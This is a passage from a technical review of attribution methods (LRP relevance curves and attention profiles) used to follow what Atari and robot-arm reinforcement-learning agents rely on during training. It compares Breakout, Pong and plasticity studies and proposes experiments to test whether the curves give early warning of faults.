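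To check how much the choice matters, they also repeated the Breakout analysis with frames collected afresh at each measurement. For DQN and QR-DQN, the amount of relevance on the ball differed at around 1 million training steps, and the amount on the bricks at around 4 million, but the overall shape of the curves and the final values agreed. This is reassuring for Breakout, although the tracked objects did not include the tunnel, which is the object most likely to be missing from an early agent's own frames.

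### Relative relevance and the attention profile

The two main studies add up relevance in different ways, and the difference can reverse the ranking of the objects. Lapuschkin and colleagues use *relative relevance*, which is an object's average relevance per pixel divided by the average per pixel over the whole frame:

$$r_o = \frac{R_o / A_o}{R_{\text{frame}} / A_{\text{frame}}}$$

Here R is the summed relevance and A the number of pixels, for the object o or for the whole frame. A value of 1 means that the object gets the relevance its size alone would give it. Dividing by the frame's total is necessary because better-trained networks generally predict higher Q-values. LRP distributes the Q-value among the pixels, so without this step every object's relevance would tend to rise during training.

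Beylier and colleagues use an *attention profile*, which they call the h-profile. It adds up an object's relevance without dividing by its area:

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Here X is the set of frames, and S is the set of hidden units that together account for 90 per cent of the hidden layer's relevance. R_k is the relevance of unit k, P_o is the set of the object's pixels, and the last sum is the part of unit k's map that falls on the object. The profile normally excludes the background.

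Take an invented frame of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in all. The ball is 2 pixels square, and two pixels of padding on each side make a box of 36 pixels. The brick wall covers 1,400 pixels. Suppose LRP puts 10 per cent of the relevance on the ball's box, 30 per cent on the wall and the rest elsewhere:

| Object | Pixels | Share of area | Share of relevance | Relative relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
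| Ball | 36 | 0.5% | 10% | 19.6 |
| Brick wall | 1,400 | 19.8% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Everything else | 5,620 | 79.6% | 60% | 0.75 |

The ball is 13 times as important as the wall by relative relevance, but the wall gets three times as much relevance as the ball in the attention profile. Both rankings are valid because relative relevance measures how concentrated the relevance is, which favours small objects, while the profile measures total relevance, which favours large ones. A statement that an agent "mostly relies on the bricks" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the measure used.

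An object's area in a fixed frame never changes, so the two measures rise and fall together during training, except for differences caused by how the profile treats background and dropped units. It is therefore safer to compare the timing of a change across studies than the height of a curve.

Relative relevance also depends on how the researcher draws the box. If all of the ball's 10 per cent fell on the ball itself, removing the box's padding would raise the value from 19.6 to 176. The tunnel has a similar problem because its area varies from frame to frame. A gap of 10 pixels with 2 per cent of the relevance scores 14, but a fully cleared column of 60 pixels with the same share scores 2.4. Frames with a barely started tunnel can therefore dominate the average.

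An earlier version of the attention profile behaved more like relative relevance. In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) averaged the relevance of an object's pixels instead of adding it up, counting only pixels with some relevance. On the invented frame, this version would put the ball first if every pixel had some relevance. Values from the 2024 and 2026 papers are therefore not comparable, even though both papers use the symbol h.

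### Ball, paddle and tunnel in Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks on Breakout and saved each one 200 times, once every 100,000 weight updates, an interval they call an epoch. For each of the 1,200 checkpoints, they computed LRP maps for the checkpoint's highest-scoring action and plotted the relative relevance of three objects, averaged over 500 frames.

They defined the objects so that relevance on one would not count toward another. The ball was a padded box like the one above, measured only while the ball was below the wall. The paddle was also a padded box, measured only when it did not overlap the ball's box. The tunnel was the set of pixels the agent had cleared in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall.

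The ball's relevance rose first, before the networks controlled the paddle well enough to play, and the paddle's followed a few epochs later. The tunnel's relevance began to rise after roughly 40 to 50 epochs, levelled off at about the 80th, and stayed almost constant for the remaining 120.

The researchers explain the order by how directly each object is linked to reward. The ball's position and direction are enough to predict that the score is about to change or the agent is about to lose a life. The paddle's link is indirect, because it makes later rewards possible by keeping the ball in play. A tunnel's link is the least direct, since the agent has to hit the same part of the wall many times before the ball gets through and starts scoring quickly along the top.

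This explanation is sensible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Almost every training frame contains the paddle and most contain the ball, whereas tunnels appear only once the agent can keep a game going. A network might respond to tunnels late simply because it had seen few of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could start some training games with a tunnel already open and see whether the tunnel's relevance rises earlier.

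The tunnel curve seems to have recorded the new strategy at about the time it appeared in play, rather than in advance. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the networks tried to build tunnels after roughly 40 epochs and that the tunnel regions came into focus after 50. Both figures are approximate, so the ten-epoch gap may mean nothing. But using fixed frames, the researchers could have detected a network that responded to tunnels well before it built any, and they report no such lead.

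The paddle curve leaves out the moments just before contact, because the boxes overlap whenever the ball comes within about four pixels of the paddle. Those are among the few moments when the Q-values differ much between actions, so the curve may understate how much a trained network relies on the paddle.

Lapuschkin and colleagues went on to use the same curves to compare network architectures and sizes of replay memory.

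### Snapshots compared by eye

A year earlier, Greydanus and colleagues studied training with far fewer checkpoints and no curves. They trained agents for 40 million frames on Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, and made perturbation maps of checkpoints ten million frames apart. They too used the same frames for every checkpoint, taken from games that fully trained agents had played.

Their Breakout maps were diffuse at first and later settled on the ball, the paddle and the corner of the wall where the agent tunnelled. This fits the ball, paddle and tunnel curves, even though the maps came from a different attribution method, training algorithm (A3C) and network. However, the ten-million-frame interval between checkpoints is too long to confirm the order in which the ball and the paddle became important.

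In Space Invaders, the player moves a gun along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens from behind shields. The maps of half-trained agents highlighted the shield in front of the gun, and Greydanus and colleagues concluded that these agents were firing upward without aiming. Maps from later in training highlighted individual aliens, including the high-value ship that crosses the top of the screen, which the researchers took as evidence that the agents were now aiming. In Pong, the maps changed only slightly during training, with somewhat more weight on the ball.

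These readings are based on a handful of frames that the researchers picked and interpreted themselves. Counting the shots that hit a target at each stage would have been a simple check on the claim about aiming, since an agent that aims should miss less often.

Some more recent work still compares maps by eye. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five kinds of agent for a million steps on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. He made maps at five points in training with LRP and with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that marks broad regions of the picture. One agent earned extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict, and its maps came to mark platform edges and objects to collect. The DQN agent's maps stayed diffuse, but its reward also stayed low and flat throughout. It had learned little for the maps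 to reflect, so the comparison adds little to what the reward already shows.

### When reliance shifts relative to the score

Beylier and colleagues plotted attention profiles alongside scores for Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each game and measured the profiles often enough to draw continuous curves.

In Breakout, relevance shifted early in training from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle. This shift was similar for all four algorithms and came before the agents' scores improved noticeably. The other three games had similar early dynamics, and most of the change in every profile came early in training. The algorithms diverged later in Breakout, when DQN and QR-DQN again came to rely more on the bricks.

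The early shift suggests that a network learns to pick out the useful objects before it learns what to do about them. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the early rise in the ball's relevance, suggesting that the convolutional filters had already adapted to the moving objects while the upper layers could not yet turn that information into a strategy.

However, comparing the curves with the score may make them look more informative than they are. The score is slow to reflect early progress, because an agent that has learned to follow the ball but still misses most returns scores hardly more than a random one. Other measures, such as the average Q-value that Mnih and colleagues tracked, also show early progress more clearly than the score does. Beylier and colleagues did not test whether attention profiles shift earlier than a Q-value curve. Unlike a Q-value curve, though,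 the profiles show which objects are involved.

### The order of events in a custom Pong

Beylier and colleagues followed ten A2C agents through training in each of three custom versions of Pong, one with a single ball and two with a second ball. In all three, relevance was highest first on the displayed scores, then on the ball or balls, then on the opponent's paddle, and last on the agent's own paddle. Early in training, relevance differed little between objects that look alike, such as the two balls or the two paddles, but the differences became clearer later.

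The opening stage may not involve any learning. The curves start with an untrained network, whose maps reflect the sizes and shapes on the screen, as the group's test with a double-sized ball showed. The score digits are large compared with the ball, which may be why they draw relevance at first. It would be more cautious to say that relevance starts on the digits and that training moves it away.

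The rules of the custom game may explain why the opponent's paddle comes before the agent's own. The program that controls the opponent always keeps its paddle level with the first ball, so a network could read the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, which is much larger. The profile cannot show whether the agents used the opponent's paddle this way or for something else, such as judging whether a shot would get past it.

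In Pong, the last shift in reliance was toward the agent's own paddle, which became important only when the scores started to rise. In Breakout, reliance on the paddle grew before the scores did. Shifts in reliance therefore don't always come before improvements in score, and a developer watching the paddle curve in Pong would have learned about as much from the score.

In 2024, Beylier and colleagues had reported the same late rise in agents trained on the same three versions. They picked out the periods of marked improvement in the score by hand, so they could have judged changes to coincide when the timing was only roughly similar. Neither paper reports a statistical test of the delay between the two curves over many agents, which would settle the question.

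A later experiment changed the speed of the game. When the ball moved faster but the paddles did not, agents came to rely more on their own paddle, which eventually received more relevance than the opponent's. They also needed about 4 million steps to learn the game instead of about 3 million. The shift toward their own paddle makes sense, because a faster ball leaves less time to correct a badly placed paddle. This experiment gives cleaner evidence than the ones with larger objects, because the objects look the same at any speed, but it used only three agents for each setting.

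### Senses instead of objects

The attention profile can be used on inputs other than pictures. Beylier and colleagues also applied it to a PPO agent that controlled a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agent received camera images and *proprioception*, the body's information about the position and movement of its joints. Each "object" in the profile was a whole sense, such as proprioception.

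In one task, the arm had to reach a joystick and use it to park a remote-controlled car. At first the agent earned most of its reward for moving the hand toward the joystick, and it relied increasingly on proprioception. Once most of the reward came from parking the car in the marked area, the agent shifted toward relying on vision. In the other task, the agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. It used both senses early on, and gradually relied more on vision as it pressed the correct button more often.

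These shifts follow the reward more closely than those in the Atari games, and they are easier to interpret. The agent can guide a hand to a joystick that never moves using proprioception alone, but it needs the camera to see where the car is. A finer breakdown of the profile also fits the tasks. Over training, the agent came to rely less on the joints' accelerations and more on their velocities, which the group links to the need to control movement speed.

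### How many maps the method needs

Beylier and colleagues objected in 2024 that the Breakout method, which saves 200 copies of a network, takes a lot of memory and gives no results until training has ended. Memory is a minor problem for the standard Atari network. Its 1.7 million weights take up about 7 megabytes at four bytes each, so all 1,200 checkpoints fit into roughly 8 gigabytes. The problem becomes serious for larger networks, since 200 checkpoints of a network with a billion weights would need 800 gigabytes.

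Lapuschkin and colleagues had to finish training before they could compute the maps, because they took their frames from the fully trained agent. A developer who already has suitable frames, from an earlier agent or a human player, can compute the maps as soon as each checkpoint exists and then delete the checkpoint. The fixed set of frames in the later study also required training first, because half of the agents that supplied it were trained.

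Computing the maps takes little compute compared with training. One Breakout run made 20 million updates on 32 situations each, or 640 million passes through the network. Mapping 1,000 frames at each of 200 checkpoints takes 200,000 LRP maps, about 0.03 per cent of the number of training passes. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues would need 256 network runs for each map, or 51 million in total, about 8 per cent of the number of training passes.

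The attention profile, as Beylier and colleagues describe it, takes more computation than an ordinary LRP map because it requires a separate backward pass from each hidden unit kept. A single pass from all the kept units together would give the same profile.

The number of frames affects both computing time and precision. In 2024 the group used 150 frames sampled from ten games. For the later study they tested 3,072 combinations, varying the number of frames between 5 and 200 and the share of hidden-layer relevance they kept between 10 and 100 per cent. The number of frames changed the exact values, but the overall pattern was stable even with few frames, so they used 50 to save time.

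Fifty frames are enough to compare common objects, but they can easily miss rare situations. If a situation occurs in one frame out of a hundred, a random set of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of leaving it out. The group also kept only frames in which every object was present and none overlapped. This makes the labels unambiguous but excludes the moment when the ball touches the paddle, much as the padded boxes did in the 2019 study.

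### Object labels made by hand

The method only covers objects that someone has chosen to track. For the Atari games, Beylier and colleagues read the coordinates of moving objects from the console's memory, using a published list of what each address holds, and marked stationary objects by their fixed screen positions. In the custom Pong, they identified objects by colour. For the arm, they used the simulator's own labels.

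The lists of objects are short and leave out important ones. For Breakout, the group tracked the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score. They did not track the tunnel, so their Breakout curves could not have reproduced the most striking result of 2019. For Ms. Pac-Man, they tracked the player's character, the ghosts, the fruit, the remaining lives and the score, but not the dots, which the player has to eat to clear the maze. If an agent steered entirely by the dots, its profile would show only the small amounts of relevance that fell on the tracked objects.

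Labels can also be wrong or too coarse. The group tested this on the car-parking task by labelling the same 100 observations at four levels of detail, from four large objects (the simulated person, the car, the target and the controller) down to every geometric part in the simulator. They then corrupted the labels at random by swapping them, deleting objects or enlarging outlines. Profiles based on large objects changed most when an object went missing, because each object held a large share of the relevance. The most detailed profiles were more sensitive to swapped labels. These results come from one trained agent, and the group warn that the finest parts may be smaller than the maps can resolve.

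Beylier and colleagues suggest that automatic segmentation, in which another neural network outlines the objects in a picture, could replace some of the manual work. It would not supply every label a game needs, because a network trained on ordinary photographs might well outline the paddle but would not have learned to treat a gap in a wall as an object.

Agents also use relations between objects. To return the ball in Breakout, an agent needs to know how far the paddle is from where the ball will land. That distance has no pixels of its own, so separate curves for the ball and the paddle cannot show whether the network has learned it. Beylier and colleagues partly addressed this in 2024 with a second measure, which records the combinations of objects that individual hidden units respond to. A unit counts as responding to an object if the object's average relevance is more than a quarter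 of the average for the unit's most relevant object. In trained Pong agents, the units responded mainly to the ball alone, or to the ball together with either the agent's or the opponent's paddle. A unit that responds to both ball and paddle could be computing the distance between them, but it could equally be adding two separate signals.

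## Whether the curves reveal faults in architecture or training set-up early

Lapuschkin and colleagues claimed that their relevance curves can show an agent's progress while it still plays too badly for its score to mean much, and they expected that "this will be useful to correct the network architecture early on". They divide the network into lower layers, which track the ball and the paddle, and upper layers, which choose what to do. A developer would compare the curves with the play to find which layers are at fault. If an agent plays badly although relevance has settled on the ball, the fault is likely in the upper layers, whereas if relevance never settles on the ball, it is probably in the lower ones.

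Predicting a fault is harder than locating one. To correct a network early, a developer must know from the first checkpoints that it will fail, and the curves must show this sooner or more reliably than the score does.

### Three networks on Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the curves for three architectures. "Nature" is the standard 2015 network, named after the journal that published it. "NIPS" is the smaller 2013 network, named after a conference. "Small" has the same convolutional layers as Nature but connects them directly to the four outputs.

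| | NIPS | Nature | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 2 (16 and 32 filters) | 3 (32, 64 and 64 filters) | 3 (32, 64 and 64 filters) |
| Fully connected layers | 2 (256 units, then 4 outputs) | 2 (512 units, then 4 outputs) | 1 (4 outputs) |
| Weights, without biases | 677,000 | 1,686,000 | 90,000 |
| Relevance on ball and paddle | rises about 5 epochs after Nature's | rises early | rises very early |
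| Relevance on the tunnel | rises in two stages, ends above Nature's | rises from about epoch 40 to 50 | never takes off |

The NIPS network's delay of five epochs amounts to 500,000 weight updates, or 2.5 per cent of the training run. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that fewer convolutional layers slow object recognition but do not prevent the network from developing a strategy later. The comparison can't confirm that depth caused the delay, because the NIPS network also has half as many filters per layer and half as many hidden units.

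The Small network learned to follow the ball with the paddle but returned it only three times out of four and never reached human level. Its design probably explains much of this. It has no hidden layer, so each Q-value is a weighted sum of local features, each covering a patch of 36 by 36 pixels. The network can add up evidence about a ball near the wall and a paddle at the bottom, but it cannot represent anything that depends on their combination, such as whether the ball will land on the paddle.

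### What the early curves would have told a developer

A developer who compared the three networks after the first few epochs and dropped the one slowest to respond to the ball would have dropped NIPS, the design Mnih and colleagues had used in 2013 to easily beat a practised human player. The developer would have kept Small, which turned out to play the worst of the three even though its curves looked the best.

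Small's flat tunnel curve distinguished it from the others. But the tunnel curve of a healthy Nature network is also flat until epoch 40 or 50, so a developer would have had to wait for a fifth to a quarter of the training run before a flat curve could indicate a fault.

By then Small's score was very probably already visibly lower than the Nature networks' scores. An agent that misses one ball in four makes three returns per ball on average, or about 15 in a game of five balls, and early in a game each return breaks roughly one brick. The Nature networks were already playing well enough at epoch 40 to attempt tunnels. Lapuschkin and colleagues do not plot the three networks' scores against training time, the plot most needed to assess the early-correction claim, so we cannot tell exactly when the scores separated.

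The flat tunnel curve may also be a result of poor play rather than a clue to its cause. With about 15 returns a game, Small would seldom have opened tunnels during training, so it had little chance to learn their value.

The claim is stronger as a method of diagnosis. Small's relevance settles on the ball early but it plays poorly, which suggests a fault in the upper layers, where it lacks a layer. NIPS has fewer lower layers, which fits the late appearance of relevance on the ball. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues knew how the networks differed before they interpreted the curves, and they compared only three. An agent may also track the ball and play badly for reasons unrelated to its architecture, such as an unsuitable learning rate. The positive-only form of LRP also hardly reflects the output layer, so a developer would have to infer a fault there by elimination, from a normal curve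 and a bad score.

The division between seeing and deciding is less clear than it sounds. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) describes agents that learned to play even though their convolutional layers kept their random starting weights throughout training. Five such agents finished Pong with scores between 16 and 20. On a version of Breakout without random action repeats, three scored 221, 303 and 351, compared with 388 for an agent with trained convolutional layers. They learned very slowly, and in Pong they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero.

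Lapuschkin and colleagues took the early rise in the ball curve as a sign that the convolutional filters had adapted to moving objects. In an agent with frozen filters, any change in the curve must come from the layers above. If that agent's ball curve also rose, a rise in an ordinary agent's curve would not show which layers had improved.

Lapuschkin and colleagues did not use the curves to choose an architecture or to repair one.

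### Replay memory in the 2019 experiments

The same group also compared replay memories of 50,000, 1 million and 5 million transitions. Relevance shifted toward the tunnel with all three. The smallest memory produced an earlier, more gradual shift that ended at a lower level. The largest produced a later, more abrupt shift, after which relevance was the most concentrated on the tunnel.

The researchers' explanation is that a large memory stays full of clumsy early games for a long time. A memory of 5 million transitions discards nothing until the agent has made 5 million moves. A small memory discards the early games quickly but holds too few expert ones for the agent to learn the tunnel strategy properly.

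This is plausible, but it gives a developer no rule for choosing a memory size. An early rise in tunnel relevance went with a weaker final response to the tunnel, so the most promising curve at epoch 40 again did not end highest. The curves also don't show which memory size produced the best player.

### Four algorithms and the brick-recolouring test

The stronger evidence for the curves comes from a comparison of training algorithms. Beylier and colleagues trained DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents, which differed in their learning rule and in related settings such as the learning rate.

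In Breakout, the bricks' share of the attention profile ended at about 60 per cent for DQN and QR-DQN but only about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. The profiles also differed by algorithm in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The group measured the separation with a statistic called R, which is 0 when agents trained with the same algorithm are no more alike than agents trained with different ones, and 1 when the groups are completely separate. It ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. (The reported p-value of 0.01 is the lowest that the test could give, since the group compared the result with 99 random regroupings.)

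DQN was the only algorithm whose relevance on the bricks rose early in training. At the same time, its score levelled off at around 200, while the other three algorithms went on to reach about 400. Because the two changes coincided, the brick curve gave no advance warning of the plateau, although it was a clue to the cause.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play. They tested all ten agents of each algorithm after every million training steps, with ten games in each condition, and computed the relative change in score:

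$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

A value of 0 means that recolouring made no difference, and −1 means that the agent scored nothing. DQN and QR-DQN fell close to −1 during training, while A2C and PPO stayed near 0. As a control, the group recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which changed a similar number of pixels but did not lower the performance of any of the four algorithms.

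QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so its score gave no sign that a new brick colour would ruin its performance, but its attention profile did. This supports a modest version of the 2019 claim, that the curves reveal a weakness the score does not show.

The weakness did not come from the architecture, however, since all four algorithms used the same layers up to the output. The group also did not test whether a profile early in training predicts how fragile the agent will be later. A2C and PPO put about a fifth of their relevance on the bricks and lost almost nothing, so an object's share of relevance does not reliably measure how much the agent depends on it. The recolouring test finds the weakness without any map and takes a few games per agent. The map can suggest which object to recolour, which would be more useful in a game with dozens of objects than in Breakout.

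### Why DQN relied on the bricks

Unlike A2C and PPO, DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay memory. To test whether the memory caused the difference, Beylier and colleagues trained agents with memories of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million transitions, three for each size. For DQN, relevance on the bricks rose from about 25 per cent with small memories to about 60 per cent with large ones. Agents with smaller memories coped better with recoloured bricks, even where their scores in the normal game were similar.

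The group suggest that a large memory lets the network train repeatedly on rare but informative events, such as particular patterns of missing bricks. A small memory keeps the training data close to what the agent is currently doing, as in A2C and PPO. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so memory size is probably only part of the explanation.

Of these experiments, this one came closest to using the curves to correct a training set-up. An odd profile led the researchers to suspect the replay memory, and changing the memory reduced the weakness. But they worked backward from fully trained agents, so they diagnosed the weakness after training rather than correcting it early.

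The two groups' results on memory may describe a single effect. Beylier and colleagues marked the bricks by fixed screen positions, so their figure for the bricks may well include relevance on gaps in the wall, such as tunnels. A larger memory therefore seems to have moved relevance toward the wall in both experiments. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted this as an advanced strategy, while Beylier and colleagues interpreted it as a harmful bias. Both could be right, because an agent can benefit from tunnels and still fail when the bricks around them change colour. The curve alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a rise is good or bad.

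### Diagnostics that need no attribution map

A developer who wants early warning has other things to measure. Many of them concern *plasticity*, a network's ability to keep learning from new data, which reinforcement-learning agents often lose during training. The best-known sign is the share of dormant neurons. In a layer of H neurons, neuron i gets the score

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

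where h_i(x) is its activation on input x and 𝔼 denotes the average over many inputs. A neuron counts as dormant if its score is at or below a small threshold. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the measure, found that the dormant share rises steadily as DQN agents train on Atari games.

Dormant neurons have helped researchers find a fault in an architecture. Larger networks often play worse than small ones in reinforcement learning, and *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar and Castro, 2025) investigated why on 20 Atari games. Sokar and Castro made every layer four times as wide and found many dormant neurons in the fully connected layer but few in the convolutional ones. They then enlarged only the first fully connected layer, until the network had as many weights as the fully enlarged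 one. Performance dropped by almost the same amount, so the fault lay where the convolutional and fully connected layers join.

About 1.6 million of the standard Atari network's 1.7 million weights are at this join. Sokar and Castro repaired it by averaging each feature map to a single number before passing it on, which would leave about 33,000 weights there in the standard network. Performance improved at every network size they tried and on the full set of 60 games.

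Sokar and Castro also made attribution maps, using Grad-CAM. The enlarged network's maps highlighted irrelevant background, while the repaired network's maps highlighted the important parts of the screen. The maps agreed with the diagnosis, but Sokar and Castro had located the fault with neuron counts and enlargement tests. They took those counts at the end of training, so the counts were not an early warning either.

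Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to the idea in the 2019 paper. They worked with simulated robots that learn from camera images. Each agent had an encoder (the convolutional layers), an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. The researchers tracked the share of active neurons in each part and compared agents trained with and without data augmentation (slight alterations to the training images). Augmentation greatly improved performance. It also raised the share of active neurons in the critic, but the shares in the encoder and the actor changed in much the same way with or without it.

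Two further experiments, neither of which used a heatmap, confirmed that the fault lay in the critic rather than the encoder. Ma and colleagues first replaced the encoder with a frozen one pretrained on photographs. Augmentation still made a large difference, so poor vision could not be the main cause. They then restored the critic's ability to learn by adding fresh weights that left its current output unchanged. This clearly improved learning in agents that had trained without augmentation.

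They also used the measurement to adjust training as it ran. An agent can learn faster with more weight updates per step of play, but too many updates early in training permanently damage the critic. Their method starts with one update every two steps and checks the critic's share of active neurons every 50 episodes. Once that share changes by less than 0.001 between checks, the method switches to two updates per step. On a task in which a four-legged robot learns to run, the average return after 2 million steps was 784, compared with 579 for the low rate throughout and 417 for the high rate throughout. No one has shown a comparable use of relevance curves.

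### Where neuron counts and feature rank mislead

Counts of inactive neurons also have serious weaknesses. Norton's Pong agents with frozen convolutional layers reached expert play with only 3 to 8 of the 64 neurons in the next layer still alive. The number depended heavily on the picture's brightness. Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, and when Norton subtracted the average screen from every frame, the number of live neurons rose from 3–6 to 59–63. In Pong this also made learning much faster, but more live neurons did not always help. In Breakout, a lower learning rate in that layer kept more neurons alive, but the agents scored worse.

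How well the measure works also depends on the type of network. Liu, Wu and colleagues found that it works poorly in networks with parallel branches, normalisation layers or activation functions that let negative values through (*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, 2025). They propose measuring the strength of the training signal each neuron receives instead of its activity. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), nobody knows whether dormant neurons cause the loss of plasticity or merely accompany it.

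Another common measure is the *effective rank* of a layer's features, roughly the number of independent ways in which its activations vary. A low rank means that many neurons duplicate one another. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), the methods that did best on a set of miniature Atari games generally kept a higher rank and fewer dormant neurons. However, *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) compared several training methods and found that effective rank put them in order on one image benchmark but not on another, where the curves kept crossing. In *PRIME* (2026), which trained groups of drones to provide emergency communications, the agents with the highest rank had about 40 per cent dormant neurons, and their policy was no better.

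Some alternatives to relevance curves, such as neuron counts, take less computation but are no easier to interpret. Neuron counts can show that a layer has stopped learning, but they could not have shown that QR-DQN depended on the bricks. A developer might use the counts to look for faults in the network and the curves to look for unwanted dependence on particular objects.

### An experiment that would settle the claim

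The early-correction claim is a claim about prediction, and researchers have already tested another internal measure in the right way. Fernández-Hernández, Dolz and colleagues (2026), in *When Learning Rates Go Wrong*, trained PPO agents on three simple tasks with 13 learning rates and ten random seeds each, 390 runs in all. They gave every network the same fixed set of inputs and recorded the fraction p_j of inputs on which each hidden neuron j was active. Their indicator for a layer of d neurons is approximately

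$$\text{OUI} \approx \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(1 - 2\left|p_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|\right)$$

A neuron that is active on half the inputs contributes 1 to the indicator, one that is active on 90 per cent contributes 0.2, and one that is always on or always off contributes nothing. The researchers computed the indicator after 10 per cent of training and used it to try to predict which runs would finish in the top fifth for their task.

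They also tested the early score by itself, the comparison missing from the work on relevance curves. A rule based on the score alone selected 26 runs, of which 11 succeeded. A rule that combined the score with the indicator selected 11 runs, of which 9 succeeded. The improvement is large but rests on few runs, and it shrank when the rules were set to find more of the successful runs. At the broadest setting, the combined rule was right 38 per cent of the time, the same as the score alone, while the indicator alone was right 50 per cent of the time.

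Fernández-Hernández and colleagues varied the learning rate but not the architecture. Testing the 2019 claim would require training many architectures, with different numbers of convolutional layers, filters and hidden units, several times each on several games. At 10 per cent of training, researchers would record the score, the average Q-value, the share of dormant neurons, the activation indicator and the relevance on each object, using fixed frames from an earlier agent or a human player.

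They would then fit one model that predicts final failure from the early score alone, a second that adds the measures requiring no map, and a third that also adds the relevance curves. They would need to test these models on architectures not used in the fitting, because otherwise a model could simply learn that Small-type networks fail. The curves would be worth including if the third model made clearly fewer mistakes than the second. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) shows that the general approach can work outside reinforcement learning. It predicted failed training runs almost perfectly from the first five epochs in six domains, and checked the predictions on held-out runs.

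Even if the curves are predictive, they may not help developers repair faults. To test this, a team could plant faults in a set of networks by removing a convolutional layer from some, removing a hidden layer from others, and giving a third group a bad learning rate. Developers who did not know which network had which fault would try to find and fix it, half using the curves and half using only the scores and neuron counts. The team would give both groups the same computing budget and compare the final scores of their repaired agents.

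## Following the heatmap through a game: Breakout tunnels and Video Pinball nudging

A training curve averages relevance over hundreds of frames, so it doesn't show the order in which an agent uses the objects on the screen. Researchers can recover that order by following one trained agent through one game and computing a heatmap for every decision it makes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for Breakout and Video Pinball, and asked whether the agents were cheating.

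### A whole game in one picture

Looking through hundreds of maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in each row of pixels, which reduced each 84-by-84-pixel map to a single column of 84 numbers. They then set the columns side by side to make a strip with time on the horizontal axis and height on the game screen on the vertical axis.

The flattening keeps the total relevance but discards horizontal position. The paddle moves only sideways, so it stays at the same height in the strip. A tunnel at the left edge of the wall looks the same as one at the right. The method still works for Breakout because the ball, the wall and the paddle are at different heights most of the time.

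The trained agent's strip shows a zigzag as the relevance follows the ball up and down. The researchers point out that this tracks the ball without a program written to do so. They made strips of the same 500 frames for the network after 2, 20 and 200 epochs of training, and the relevance gathered into a narrower band each time. In strips made from gradient maps, the zigzag was visible but much more blurred.

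The published strips are better for judging the timing of relevance than its amount, because the researchers scaled the values and took their square roots to make faint relevance visible. A spot with 4 per cent of the maximum relevance therefore appears at 20 per cent of the maximum brightness.

### Frames in which the choice of action matters

On most frames of Breakout it makes almost no difference what the agent does next. To find the exceptions, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the gap between the best and the worst action as a fraction of the best:

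$$\Delta q = \frac{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}{q_{\max}}$$

Here are invented Q-values for two frames, one with the ball high above the paddle and one with the ball about to land just to the right of the paddle.

| Action | Ball far away | Ball about to land |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.02 | 2.50 |
| Fire | 3.01 | 2.50 |
| Move right | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Move left | 3.01 | 2.10 |
| Gap | 0.02 / 3.02 = 0.007 | 0.90 / 3.00 = 0.30 |

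When the ball is far away, the worst choice lowers the expected return by less than 1 per cent, because the agent has plenty of time to correct it. Moving the wrong way when the ball is about to land reduces the expected return by 30 per cent.

The researchers plotted the gap under each strip and circled the frames where it was large. After 2 epochs, the gap fluctuated strongly with no pattern, and after 20 epochs some peaks had emerged. After 200 epochs, the gap was close to zero except when a falling ball had reached the height at which the agent had to act. These peaks were small while the ball was slow and grew when the ball sped up, since a faster ball leaves less time to recover from a wrong move.

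The gap can be computed from the Q-values alone. It is useful alongside the maps because it picks out the few frames in which a map could help explain the choice between actions. Even on those frames, the map explains the Q-value of the chosen action, not its advantage over the others.

Dividing by the largest Q-value also limits the measure to games like Breakout, where the agent can only gain points. In Pong, the agent can also lose points, and its Q-values are negative when they predict a loss. If its best action is worth −0.1 and its worst −0.3, the formula gives −2, which is meaningless as a fraction.

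### How the trained agent plays Breakout

Early in the game, nearly all the relevance is on the ball. The paddle gets strong relevance only briefly, when the ball is coming down and close to it. The area around the bricks gets weak, even relevance.

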